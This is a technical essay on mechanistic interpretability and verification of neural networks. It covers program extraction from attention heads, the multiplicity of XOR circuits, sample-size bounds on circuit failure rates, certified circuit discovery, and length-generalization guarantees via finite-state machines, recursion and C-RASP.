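### From recurrent networks to language models

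Recurrent networks read a sequence one item at a time and update an internal state at each step. A small one may behave like a finite state machine, which is a list of states with rules for moving between them. For example, a machine needs two states to check whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. According to Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Michaud and colleagues (2024) converted recurrent networks trained on algorithmic tasks into finite state machines, then produced Python code using symbolic regression, a search for formulas that fit data. Michaud's team left transformers and larger networks for later work.

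Hayes and colleagues themselves studied four language models, including GPT-2 and a Llama model with three billion parameters, and described them one attention head at a time:

1. Run the model on simple stories and record how much attention each token pays to the others.
2. Show another language model the strongest attention weights, and ask it for a Python function that predicts the head's attention from the text alone.
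3. Score the function, show the language model its best and worst predictions, and ask for one revision.
4. Once every head has a function, give each head the best-scoring function in the whole collection.

The final collection had 1,664 functions, one for each head in the four models, and cost about $150 to produce.

The score measures the overlap between predicted and actual attention. It is the sum of the smaller of the two weights at each pair of tokens, divided by the sum of the larger ones. If a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the first token and 0.2 on the previous one, while the function puts everything on the first, the overlap is 0.8 divided by 1.2, or 67%. For GPT-2, the average overlap was 69% in the main results and 61% in an appendix. For the Llama model, it was 79%. A function with a score in this range can therefore miss a fifth of a head's attention. Many of the well-matched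 heads in GPT-2 attend mainly to the first token.

Hayes and colleagues also tested the functions by replacing the heads' own attention weights with them. The functions determine only where a head reads, and the model's original weights still determine what it copies. Replacing a quarter of the heads, starting with the best matches, raised perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) by as little as 16% on average. Scores on six question-answering benchmarks held up until they had replaced 30 to 40% of the heads. They conclude that the functions capture almost everything those heads do.

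The benchmark results don't support so strong a conclusion. When Hayes and colleagues deleted the same heads instead of replacing them with functions, GPT-2's scores were almost the same as with the functions until about half the heads were gone. The same was true of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, up to about a third. Many of these heads may contribute little to the benchmark scores. The perplexity results are better evidence, because the functions did better than deletion at every level tested in GPT-2 and the Llama model.

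Installing a program also doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* installs program heads in a GPT-2-scale model. It reports an experiment on a much smaller model, in which ordinary retraining restored the model's answers by teaching it to bypass the program.

### What a failed extraction shows

When no readable program comes out, the network may not contain one, the language may be unable to express it briefly, or the search may have missed it. Huang and colleagues favor the first explanation, at least for networks that fail on long inputs. They examined six networks that were almost perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but much worse on inputs of 101 to 150. When they required a match only on the shorter inputs, they could decompile three of the six. They still could not decompile the other three, which suggests that a network can get nearly every short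 input right without using a simple algorithm for those inputs.

This explanation is less convincing for the five formal-language networks that scored 100% at every length tested and still could not be decompiled. One was trained on strings that end in a 0 followed by any number of 2s. A programmer could check for this pattern in one line of Python, but Huang and colleagues note a theoretical result that C-RASP, a relative of RASP built around counting, cannot express it. D-RASP is closely related to C-RASP, so the choice of programming language may explain this failure.

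Another of the five networks was trained on brackets nested up to three deep. Huang and colleagues extracted programs for depths 2, 4 and 12, so the language can almost certainly express one for depth 3. Extraction failed for this network because holding the amount of rescaling in layer normalization constant changed too many of its answers. The network may use a different algorithm from the others, or it may use the same one in a form that the method can't rewrite.

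Searches also miss programs that exist. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their training often fails to find programs known to solve the task. Hayes and colleagues found that for 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% of those in TinyLlama, the best function was one written for a different head. Using the best function instead of the head's own raised the average overlap in TinyLlama from 28% to 67%. Someone who had tried only each head's own function would have thought that most of TinyLlama's heads had no good short description.

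### Whether compiled networks are a fair test

Testing a method on networks known to contain a program can show how often it misses one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* lists two collections of RASP programs, one of 121 and one of 86, that could be used for this. If a method can't recover the program from a Tracr network, where every variable has its own dimensions, it will probably do poorly on trained networks too.

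Success on a Tracr network is weaker evidence because its attention is all-or-nothing, its variables never share dimensions, and it has no layer normalization. Layer normalization stopped Huang and colleagues on the five accurate formal-language networks, so a test on Tracr networks would not have revealed that weakness. Lindner and colleagues say that their networks are not necessarily realistic. They also experimented with compressing the residual stream, which forces variables to share dimensions.

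InterpBench uses transformers trained with interchange interventions to carry out the same computations as compiled ones, so that their weights look more like those of an ordinary network. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) applied this training to 30 more programs and kept the 8 networks that passed their checks. The resulting benchmark overrepresents programs whose networks can pass those checks. It may also favor methods based on interchange interventions, since the networks were trained to respond correctly to them.

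Tan and colleagues used these networks to train a tool that predicts which connections belong to a circuit. Its median score on 16 networks held out from training was 0.946, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They limit their conclusions to networks of this kind because they know of no established way to get provably correct circuits for real transformers.

Compiled networks also contain only algorithms written in advance, by a person or, for the 121 programs, by GPT-4. Weiss and colleagues' one-layer sorting network seems to have learned a method that was not in their program, bucket sort. Testing a tool on a network compiled from that program would show whether the tool can recover the two-layer algorithm, but not whether it would identify bucket sort.

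## What agreement on a finite set of inputs establishes

XOR ("exclusive or") is a function of two bits that outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It has only four possible inputs, so anyone can test a network on all of them and know whether it computes XOR correctly. This test doesn't establish how the network computes its outputs, or whether a network that works at one input size also works at larger ones.

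### Eighty-five circuits for one function

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations of a small network that agree with it on every input. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then searched its subnetworks for circuits that get all four inputs right on their own. They found 85 such circuits. They then looked for ways to read each circuit as a diagram of logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit. The network therefore had about 45,500 explanations, all of which gave the right output on all four inputs.

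One source of ambiguity is that a neuron's activity varies continuously, while a gate's output is either on or off. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0.1 when both input bits are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. The neuron is an OR gate if any activity above 0.3 counts as "on", but an AND gate if the cut-off is 0.7.

Starting from the algorithm didn't single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could represent their variables. They found a total of 159 minimal alignment maps with perfect scores across the two algorithms.

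The median number of valid explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as networks got larger, and the number fell when a network learned several functions at once. A network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* (2026), a follow-up on small networks trained on Boolean functions, also reports many more equivalent circuits in wider networks. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly related to uniqueness, so a sparser network won't necessarily have a single valid circuit.

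Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation may not need to be unique. People who only want to predict or deliberately change a network's outputs may be satisfied with any explanation that lets them do so. That is reasonable on the four inputs, where all 85 circuits give the same outputs. On other inputs the circuits may give different outputs, and then the researcher's choice of circuit matters.

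### Looking for a tiebreaker

Researchers trained an even smaller XOR network, with two hidden layers of two neurons each, and tried several ways of choosing among its circuits. More than one set of neurons got all four inputs right, and each set could do so with more than one arrangement of connections. Preferring the circuit with the fewest connections didn't identify a single circuit, because two circuits could have the same number of connections but different wiring.

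The researchers then added random noise to the four exact inputs, and every circuit began to disagree with the full network. The two best candidates were circuits 34 and 44. Circuit 44 seemed to follow the network's raw output more closely around the input (0, 0), but circuit 34 gave the same final bit as the network more often. The researchers also stretched the inputs, for example by replacing (0, 1) with (0, 10), for which the answer should still be 1, but this did not distinguish the two circuits.

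That network had seen noisy inputs in training. A second network, trained with almost no noise, gave clearer rankings of its circuits, but the ranking depended on the test. Circuit 44 did better than circuit 47 on noisy inputs but worse on stretched ones. Some circuits beat the full network on noisy inputs. Training on four nearly exact points barely constrains what a network does between or beyond them, so the behavior of its circuits there may be weak evidence of how it computes XOR.

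Interventions on the neurons were more informative. In the first network, circuit 34 predicted the effects of ordinary interventions slightly better than circuit 44 did. But pushing the neurons outside either circuit to extreme values changed the network's answer, which shouldn't happen if those neurons are irrelevant. The circuits differed most clearly when the researchers swapped activity between inputs to see how far the neurons outside each circuit could produce or disrupt the right answer. Circuit 34 did best. But all the wirings of circuit 34 that the researchers compared got the same score, so they could choose a set of neurons but couldn't determine how those neurons connect.

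### How many failures 256 passes allow

Most domains are too large to run in full, so researchers test a sample. Suppose a circuit matches an algorithm on 256 randomly drawn inputs out of 256. If the circuit fails on a share p of the domain, each draw has a chance of 1 − p of missing the failures. The chance that all 256 draws miss them is

(1 − p)²⁵⁶.

For p = 5%, that is about two in a million, so a failure rate that high is hard to believe after a clean test. For p = 1%, it is about 7.6%, which is unremarkable. At 95% confidence, the test rules out only the failure rates that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

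p = 1 − 0.05^(1/256) ≈ 0.0116,

or about 1.2%. So 256 passes without a failure are still compatible with a circuit that is wrong on one input in 86.

The limit on the failure rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of passes. A limit of one failure in a thousand requires about 3,000 passes, and one in a million requires about three million.

The calculation assumes that the draws are independent and that nobody used them to choose the circuit. It applies only to inputs drawn in the same way. If all the failures occur on one rare kind of input, the 1.2% figure may be correct for the test distribution, but a user who mostly supplies that kind of input may see failures nearly every time.

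A similar calculation works for graded errors, which measure how far off the circuit is. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate how many random inputs it takes to put an upper limit on a given percentile of the errors. With 59 inputs, the largest error in the sample has a 95% chance of being at least the 95th percentile of all errors. An upper limit on the 99.9th percentile, with 99.9% confidence, takes 31,236 inputs under their settings, and the errors on the remaining 0.1% of inputs could still be any size.

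### Published circuits at their worst

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also went looking for the worst errors in three published circuits. One was the Mary-and-John circuit. Another, from a four-layer model, predicts which function parameter a piece of Python documentation will describe next. The third, from GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year.

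Each circuit ran on one input while the rest of the model took its activity from a second input. For each task, the test covered all one million pairings of 1,000 sampled inputs of each kind. Disagreement was measured by the KL divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the full model's, which is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Worst found | Average with matched second inputs |
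|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 0.59 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 1.38 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 0.08 |

In the worst Mary-and-John case, Tiffany and Sean go to a house and Sean gives a basketball to someone. GPT-2 small's top prediction is "Tiffany", while the circuit's is "them". Six of the ten worst cases involve a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit. The other four involve a basketball, so romantic objects can't be the whole explanation. The test sentences used only eight different objects, and the circuit may do worse on others.

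Seven of the ten worst cases for the Python circuit shared the same second input, which had a parameter called "file". In all seven, the circuit predicted "file", although that word didn't appear in the text it was completing. The later-year circuit was much more robust, and its top prediction matched the model's in all ten of its worst cases.

The choice of second input accounts for much of the disagreement. The original tests of these circuits used more closely matched pairs, for example with the same object and place in both sentences, and this matching lowers the average for the Mary-and-John circuit from 5.15 to 0.59. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend their harsher test by pointing out that, according to the published explanation, the circuit doesn't use the object or the place, so changing them outside the circuit should do no harm. I think they are right to test what the explanation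 implies. Matching also doesn't remove the bad cases, since the worst Mary-and-John error was still more than 15 standard deviations above the average.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) applied stricter standards to the same three circuits and three others. The equivalence test requires the circuit and the full model to outscore each other about equally often. The independence test removes the circuit and requires the remaining model's scores to be statistically unrelated to the intact model's. The minimality test looks for connections that the circuit doesn't need.

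Two circuits compiled with Tracr passed all three tests. A circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed the independence and minimality tests, and the Python circuit passed only the minimality test. The Mary-and-John and later-year circuits failed all three.

The later-year circuit could fail the equivalence test, as it did, even though its worst cases are mild. A circuit that always scores slightly below the model never outscores it, so it fails the test even if the gap is small on every input. Passing can also be weak evidence, because a circuit passes unless the data show a difference, and a small sample may not show one.

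### Failures that random tests hardly ever reach

Random inputs are especially unlikely to expose failures that depend on a long, unlikely pattern in the input. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) described an early case. The Neural GPU, a network that applied the same layers repeatedly to a row of digits, could learn to add and multiply long numbers. The trained adders got more than 99% of long random sums right, even though one wrong digit in a 100-digit answer counted as a failure.

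Most of the adders couldn't carry a digit very far. Price and colleagues trained 1,121 decimal adders from different random starting points, and most became unreliable when a carry had to pass through more than six digits, as it does in 9,999,999 + 1. For 94% of the 1,121, the error rate passed 50% at carries of between seven and nine digits.

A random test would almost never reveal this. The chance that a carry runs for k digits from a given place is about 10⁻ᵏ, so a carry of seven digits should appear in at most about one in 100,000 random 100-digit sums. A test of 256 random sums would probably contain none, and the conclusion that the adder fails on less than 1.2% of random sums would be true. But anyone who knows how carrying works could expose the problem with a few sums like the one above.

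Networks trained to multiply, with an error rate below 1% on random 100-digit numbers, often failed on single digits with a long row of zeros in front. One network got 38 of the 100 possible pairs wrong. Price and colleagues give an example in which a network answers 2 × 2 correctly but fails when 99 zeros precede each 2. Networks trained from different starting points failed on different padded pairs, so averaging several networks could fix this problem, but not the failures on long carries, which all the networks shared.

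### Fresh prompts

Researchers often select a circuit using the same inputs they later count as evidence for it, which violates an assumption behind the 1.2% figure. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* reports how much difference this reuse made for its quotation-mark task and for a similar task, closing a bracket with the matching type.

Each round used one set of prompts to select a circuit for each task, then tested the circuits once on fresh prompts. Those prompts were added to the selection set for the next round.

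| Round | Prompts used for selection | Quote circuit, fresh prompts | Bracket circuit, fresh prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 256 of 256 | 247 of 256 |
| 2 | 512 | 256 of 256 | 255 of 256 |
| 3 | 768 | 511 of 512 | 512 of 512 |

The first bracket circuit was correct on all 256 prompts used to select it, but it failed on 3.5% of the fresh ones. A circuit with that failure rate would get 256 random prompts all correct only about 1 time in 10,000. The perfect score came from choosing a circuit to fit the selection prompts, and it indicated almost nothing about how the circuit would do on others.

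The quote circuits illustrate that a perfect score on fresh prompts doesn't rule out occasional failures. They passed all 256 fresh prompts in each of the first two rounds. The circuit selected in the third round, with more data, missed one prompt in 512, a failure rate of 0.2%. Even a failure rate well above that would be consistent with 256 passes.

The last bracket circuit got every fresh prompt right, but it kept 340 connections and all 144 of the model's attention heads. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* describes such a circuit as effectively unpruned, so its perfect score does little to locate the behavior within the model. The bracket and quote tasks require the same procedure with different symbols, so the difficulty of the algorithm can't explain why the bracket circuit was so much larger. The project eventually built a small quote circuit that it could verify, instead of finding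 one.

The 128 test prompts in an earlier pilot turned out to be 16 distinct prompts, each repeated eight times. Passing 16 distinct prompts limits the failure rate only to about 17%, compared with about 2.3% for 128 independent prompts.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address a circuit's dependence on its examples more directly. They run a circuit-finding method many times, each time on a random subset of the examples, and count how often it selects each component. They keep a component if it appears in a large enough share of the runs. With high confidence, the decision to keep it will then stay the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r examples, where

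r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋.

In this formula, p is the chance of deleting each example from a run, τ is the share of runs that must agree, and the brackets mean rounding down. If each run deletes 90% of the examples on average and 95% of the runs must agree, r is 5.

The method also made circuits smaller, with up to 80% fewer connections in GPT-2 small for the same or better accuracy. In a circuit for recognizing African crocodiles, the method kept neurons that responded to teeth and dropped some that responded to birds. But a stable circuit isn't necessarily correct. If nearly every photograph of a crocodile also contained water, replacing five photographs would probably not remove a neuron that responded to water.

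### Checking a whole region at once

A solver can search directly for an input where a description fails, instead of relying on random sampling to find one. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* gives an example in which a short program was meant to describe how a circuit closes quotation marks. The program agreed with the circuit on every example used to fit the program. A solver then compared the program with a small network that imitated the circuit, and found a three-token input on which they differed, a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks. For this input, the program output a double quotation mark and the circuit output a single one.

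Hadad and colleagues use a similar approach on image networks. Nobody can list all the inputs to such a network, because pixel brightness varies continuously. Neural network verifiers instead check a whole region of inputs at once, by trying to prove that no input in the region leads to a forbidden output.

A verifier normally examines one network, but the question here concerns two, the full network and the circuit. Hadad and colleagues join them into one larger network:

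1. Make a copy of the circuit, and hold everything outside it at fixed values, such as zero.
2. Feed the same input to the copy and to the full network.
3. Ask the verifier whether any input in the region makes their outputs differ by more than a chosen tolerance.

If the verifier proves that no such input exists, the circuit is input-robust on that region. The region contains every image that differs from one of a few chosen images by no more than a small, set amount.

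As with any ablation, the result can depend on the fixed values in step 1. Patching robustness addresses this by varying those values. The circuit runs on one of the chosen images, while the full network runs on a second input, which can be any point in the region. The components outside the circuit take their values from that second run. The verifier must prove that, for every second input, the circuit's output stays close enough to the network's output on the chosen image.

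To find circuits, Hadad and colleagues start with the full network and go through its components, removing each one if the remaining circuit still passes a check. In the sampling version, a circuit passes if it stays within the tolerance on the chosen images, while the certified version requires this throughout the neighborhoods of those images. They ran both versions on networks for small photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and runway images for taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). The table gives averages for input robustness.

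| Dataset | Components in network | Sampled circuit: size | Sampled: robust | Sampled: time | Certified circuit: size | Certified: robust | Certified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 100% | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 100% | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 100% | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 100% | 180 s |

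The certified circuits necessarily score 100%, because the verifier had to approve every removal, so their score is less informative than the sampled circuits' results. Most of the sampled circuits failed on inputs very close to the images on which they had passed. The certified circuits had only 0.7 to 3.3 more components on average, but finding them took roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times as long.

The results for patching robustness were similar. Circuits found by setting the missing components to zero or to their averages were robust in 33% to 63% of cases. The certified circuits were about the same size, and slightly smaller on MNIST.

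### Four meanings of "minimal"

Researchers usually prefer smaller circuits because they are easier to read, but "minimal" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with the toy network whose output always equals x₂. The network computes the XOR of six components' values. One component carries x₂, two carry x₁, two carry whether x₁ and x₂ differ, and one always carries 0. A circuit is faithful if it outputs x₂ on all four input pairs.

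- A circuit is quasi-minimal if it has at least one component whose removal breaks it. The whole network qualifies, even though the component that carries 0 does nothing.
- It is locally minimal if removing any single component breaks it. The component for x₂ and the two for x₁ together form such a circuit. Removing both x₁ components at once does no harm, since they cancel out.
- It is subset-minimal if removing any group of components breaks it. One x₁ component and one that carries whether the inputs differ form such a pair.
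- It is cardinally minimal if no faithful circuit has fewer components. The component for x₂ alone qualifies.

The stronger conditions take more work to establish. A binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit using a number of checks that grows with the logarithm of the network's size. For a locally minimal circuit, the number of checks can grow with the square of the size, and each check may be a slow call to the verifier.

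Removing components one at a time can also stop before reaching a subset-minimal circuit. It is guaranteed to reach one only if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The toy network violates this condition because the x₂ component alone is faithful, but adding a single x₁ component makes the circuit unfaithful.

Hadad and colleagues prove that the condition does hold if the verifier checks input and patching robustness together and two further assumptions are met. The region that supplies replacement values must include the whole input region, and any mixture of replacement values from different inputs must count as a possible replacement.

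Under the same condition, they can set a lower limit on the size of the smallest faithful circuit. They look for small groups of components whose removal breaks the full network. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each group, so it can't be smaller than the smallest set that includes a member of every group. In some runs on the MNIST network, the circuit they found by removing components one at a time was exactly this size.

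Even cardinal minimality is only a rule for choosing among circuits. It favors the component for x₂ alone, but the toy network's output combines all six components, and a circuit's size doesn't show which of them the network "really" relies on.

### Outside the neighborhood

The certificate for each circuit in the table covers only three images and small neighborhoods around them. For the three classification datasets, the three images all belonged to the same class. If that class is frogs, another photograph of a frog will usually lie far outside those neighborhoods, so the certificate doesn't show that the circuit's filters recognize frogs in general.

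The networks were also tiny by current standards, with 8 to 72 components to choose from. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models, but expect the tools to keep improving.

Text adds another difficulty, because words don't vary continuously as pixel values do. Changing "drink" to "kiss" replaces one token's vector with a quite different one. A neighborhood small enough to verify around one sentence would probably contain no other sentence, so verifying it would miss the kind of failure that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found in the Mary-and-John circuit.

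Like other measures of faithfulness, the certificate doesn't rule out mistakes by the network itself. Hadad and colleagues chose images that their classifiers labeled correctly, but a classifier may still mislabel a slightly altered image in the same neighborhood.

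## When checking short inputs is enough for every length

A random sample can't rule out rare failures, but a finite check can sometimes settle infinitely many cases. Two straight lines that pass through the same two points are the same line, so nobody has to compare them anywhere else. This works because straight lines can't differ in arbitrary ways. The same reasoning applies to a network and an algorithm if:

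1. the network's function belongs to a known class of functions;
2. the algorithm's function belongs to the same class;
3. any two different functions in the class give different outputs on some input of size at most N; and
4. the network and the algorithm agree on every input of size at most N.

They must then agree on inputs of every size, because any two members of the class that differ at all also differ on some input of size N or less. Running the network establishes only the fourth condition. The other three have to come from a proof or from the network's design.

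### Polynomials and finite-state machines

Two polynomials of degree at most d are identical if they agree at d + 1 points. Their difference is also a polynomial of degree at most d, so it can be zero at no more than d points unless it is zero everywhere. For example, x² and x² + x(x − 1)(x − 2) agree at 0, 1 and 2, but at 3 they give 9 and 15. The second is a cubic, so three points were too few. Without a limit on the degree, no number of points is enough, because you can always add a term that is zero at every point tested.

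A similar rule holds for finite-state machines that accept or reject a string according to the state they end in. If two machines with m and n states disagree on any string, they disagree on one of length at most m + n − 2. *Remarks on Separating Words* (2011) notes that this limit follows from the usual algorithm for simplifying such machines and that no smaller limit works for all of them.

*Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (2025) gives the reasoning for a single machine, and the same reasoning works for two machines placed side by side, with m + n states in total. Two states belong to the same group if no string of length k or less leads one to acceptance and the other to rejection. For k = 0 there are two groups, the accepting states and the rejecting ones. Each time k rises by one, either a group splits or the groups stay the same, and once they stay the same,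 they never split again. There can't be more groups than states, so the splitting ends after at most m + n − 2 steps. If the two starting states are still in the same group at k = m + n − 2, the machines accept exactly the same strings.

A tester may need to check strings up to the full length given by the formula. For example, suppose one machine has a single state and rejects every string. Another has ten states and reads strings of a's and b's. It moves to the next state at each "a", stays in the same state at each "b", and accepts once it has seen nine a's. The formula gives a length of 1 + 10 − 2 = 9. Both machines reject all 511 strings of length 8 or less, counting the empty one. Of the 512 strings of length 9, they disagree only on the string of nine a's.

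A tester who stopped at length 8 would find that the two machines agreed on every input and wrongly conclude that they always agree. Agreement on every input up to length 9 would prove that they always agree, but only if the tester knew that neither machine had more states than in this example. If the second machine could have eleven states, the tester would have to check inputs up to length 10.

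Real networks can have far too many states for this rule to help. A recurrent network that stores its state in 100 numbers of 16 bits each is a finite-state machine with up to 2¹⁶⁰⁰ states, for which the formula gives a length of more than 10⁴⁸¹. Researchers may extract a ten-state machine from such a network, but they can't use ten as the network's number of states until they prove that the network behaves like the small machine at every length, which is what they set out to show.

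### Verification by recursion

*Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (Cai, Shin and Song, 2017) avoids this problem by changing the network's design. It starts from the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, in which a recurrent network runs small programs on a scratchpad. At each step, the network receives the name of the current program, its arguments, and a few observations of the scratchpad, such as the digits under its pointers. The network then either calls another program or returns from the current one. Ordinary code moves the pointers and writes the symbols.

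To add two numbers, the original version calls one program to add the current column and another to move left, and repeats this until no digits are left. This all happens within one call, so the network's hidden state, its running memory, carries over from column to column. After 5,000 columns, the hidden state may have values it never had in shorter tests.

Cai and colleagues trained the network on examples in which the addition program calls itself after each column. The hidden state resets to zero at every call. Each call therefore runs for a fixed number of steps, and the network's behavior can't depend on how many columns it has already added.

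A sum of any length then breaks up into short sequences of step inputs, and only finitely many such sequences exist. Cai and colleagues worked out which sequences can occur in a valid problem and found a set of problems that produces all of them. They ran the network on that set and compared each step with the correct program's. If every step matches, the network is correct at every length by induction, because it handles the current column correctly and passes on a problem one column shorter.

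They did the same for two ways of sorting numbers and for topological sort, which orders points connected by arrows so that each arrow leads from an earlier point to a later one. The recursive networks passed in all four cases. The non-recursive versions had the same training problems.

| Task | Largest training problem | Problems in the verification set | Non-recursive version on random problems |
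|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3 digits | 20,181 | Correct at every length tried, up to 5,000 digits |
| Topological sort | 7 points | 73 | Correct at every size tried, up to 120 points |
| Quicksort | 5 numbers | 1 | 100% at length 7, 73% at 11, 0% at 70 |
| Bubble sort (variant) | 7 numbers | 1 | 87% at length 7, 7% at 8, 0% at 9 |

The size of the verification set depends on how much information the network receives. When adding, the network receives the digits themselves. Two neighboring columns contain four digits and may receive a carry, which gives 10⁴ × 2 = 20,000 combinations, probably most of the set. In the sorting tasks, the network receives only yes-or-no answers, such as whether one number is larger than another. Sorting a single list of ten numbers produces every sequence of answers that can occur. Cai and colleagues had to change their bubble sort to get this result, because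 the original version gave the network the numbers themselves and needed a much larger set.

The two adding networks had equally good test results. The non-recursive one made no mistakes on the random sums that Cai and colleagues tried, and it may well be correct at every length. But running it on the same 20,181 problems would not prove this, because a longer sum could put it in a hidden state that none of those problems produced. The proof for the recursive network depends on the reset, which guarantees that every step in a long problem also occurs in the short ones.

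The proof also depends on a complete list of step inputs. Cai and colleagues derived the list by reasoning about the correct program, and any input they overlooked would leave a gap in the proof. Their set for addition assumes that both numbers have the same number of digits and no leading zeros, though they say these assumptions are easy to drop. The method fails if the inputs are images of handwritten digits or recordings of speech, because the list could then be infinite.

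In *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*, Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025) later used the same idea of checking local steps, but proved that training will succeed. They describe each step of an algorithm as a set of templates, which are rules such as what to write when two bits are both 1. They train two-layer networks on the templates and run them in a loop, rounding the output each time. For adding two 10-bit numbers, 40 templates are enough, although there are about a million possible pairs. They prove that, with high probability, the average of enough such networks will execute the algorithm exactly. However, the proof treats the networks as infinitely wide, and the size of the input layer depends on the number of bits, so each length needs its own networks.

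### Programs that count

An ordinary transformer has no reset, because its attention heads can read every earlier token. To get a similar guarantee, researchers must show that the functions transformers compute belong to a manageable class. The best-studied candidate is C-RASP, the counting-based relative of RASP.

At each position in a string, a C-RASP program can check which letter is there and count how many positions so far meet a condition. It can add and subtract counts, compare the result with a constant, and combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not". The value at the last position is the program's answer. For example, this program recognizes the majority language, the set of strings with more a's than b's:

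#a − #b > 0,

where #a is the number of a's so far. Its depth is 1, because no count contains another count. A program for balanced brackets nested up to four deep has depth 2. It has to check that the opening brackets never fall behind the closing ones or get more than four ahead, so it counts the positions where this fails, and that condition itself contains counts.

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) state in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that transformers that round their numbers to a fixed number of bits, but keep the averaging inside attention exact, recognize exactly the same sets of strings as C-RASP programs. The number of layers matches the depth of the program.

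### Length complexity

Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, define the length complexity of a class of functions as the smallest N such that any two different functions in the class differ on some input of length at most N. They use it to study how long training examples must be before a learner can identify the right function. It also determines how long the inputs in a check must be. They show that a length of 2c − 2 is enough for machines with up to c states, which is consistent with the rule for two machines.

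For programs of limited size, such an N always exists, because there are finitely many pairs of programs up to a given size. Each pair that differs has a shortest input on which the two programs give different outputs, and N is the length of the longest of these inputs. But a tester needs to know N, or at least an upper limit on it. Chen and colleagues prove that an algorithm can compute such a limit if and only if an algorithm can decide, for any two programs in the class, whether they are equivalent.

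If someone can compute an upper limit, they can decide whether two programs are equivalent by running both on every input up to that length and checking whether the outputs ever differ. Conversely, if someone can decide equivalence, they can compute N. They list all the programs up to the given size, discard the equivalent pairs, and try longer and longer inputs on each remaining pair until the outputs differ. The search always ends because the programs in each remaining pair differ on some input.

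Context-free grammars, which are systems of rules that can describe the syntax of programming languages, are one familiar class that fails this test. No algorithm can decide for every pair of these grammars whether they generate the same strings. So although each pair has a length up to which checking is enough, no algorithm can compute such a length for every pair.

### One layer, and some programs with two

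Chen and colleagues found computable limits for two restricted kinds of C-RASP. The one-layer programs read strings of 0s and 1s and accept if

a × (number of 1s) − b × (length) − d > 0,

where a, b and d are whole numbers between −T and T, and a is positive. Checking strings up to a length proportional to T² is enough to tell any two such programs apart.

The size of the constants matters because a large constant can make two programs agree on every short string and differ only on longer ones. With a = 10, b = 9 and d = 10, the program rejects every string of up to 10 letters, even one made entirely of 1s, but accepts a string of eleven 1s. A program that accepts if the number of 1s is greater than the length rejects every string, so the two programs agree up to length 10 and differ at 11.

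Programs in this class also need far fewer tests at each length, because the order of the letters doesn't affect their output. A tester needs only one string for each possible number of 1s. That comes to 5,151 strings for all lengths up to 100, compared with about 2.5 × 10³⁰ for a full check. But if the network is sensitive to order, these tests could miss its mistakes.

In the two-layer programs, the first layer checks at each position whether the share of 1s so far is above each of K fixed fractions. The second layer counts how often each check succeeded, multiplies these counts by weights, and compares the total with a multiple of the string's length. For these programs, the sufficient length is T raised to a power proportional to K. Chen and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that lengths of around T^K are sometimes necessary.

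In *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) studied idealized transformers instead of programs. Given two transformers and an arbitrarily long input, they construct a short input on which each transformer behaves almost as it does on the long one. For example, if the output depends on the proportions of the different tokens that an attention head reads, ten tokens of which three are a's can stand in for a million of which 30% are a's. Two transformers that nearly agree on all the short inputs must therefore nearly agree on the long ones, although a small disagreement on short inputs can become somewhat larger on long ones.

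For one layer with rounding, the sufficient length is proportional to the larger of

2^(p/γ) and L²Δ⁷s⁶τ²/ε².

In the first expression, p is the number of bits and γ is the smallest gap between two different attention scores. In the second, L measures the size of the weights, s is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and ε is the permitted error. The network's position vectors repeat every Δ tokens, and any extra effect of distance stops after τ tokens. With a vocabulary of 64, an error of 0.1 and everything else set to 1, the second expression is already about 7 trillion. Izzo and colleagues present their formulas as a guide to which tasks need longer training examples, and formulas this loose are better suited to that than to setting the length of an actual check.

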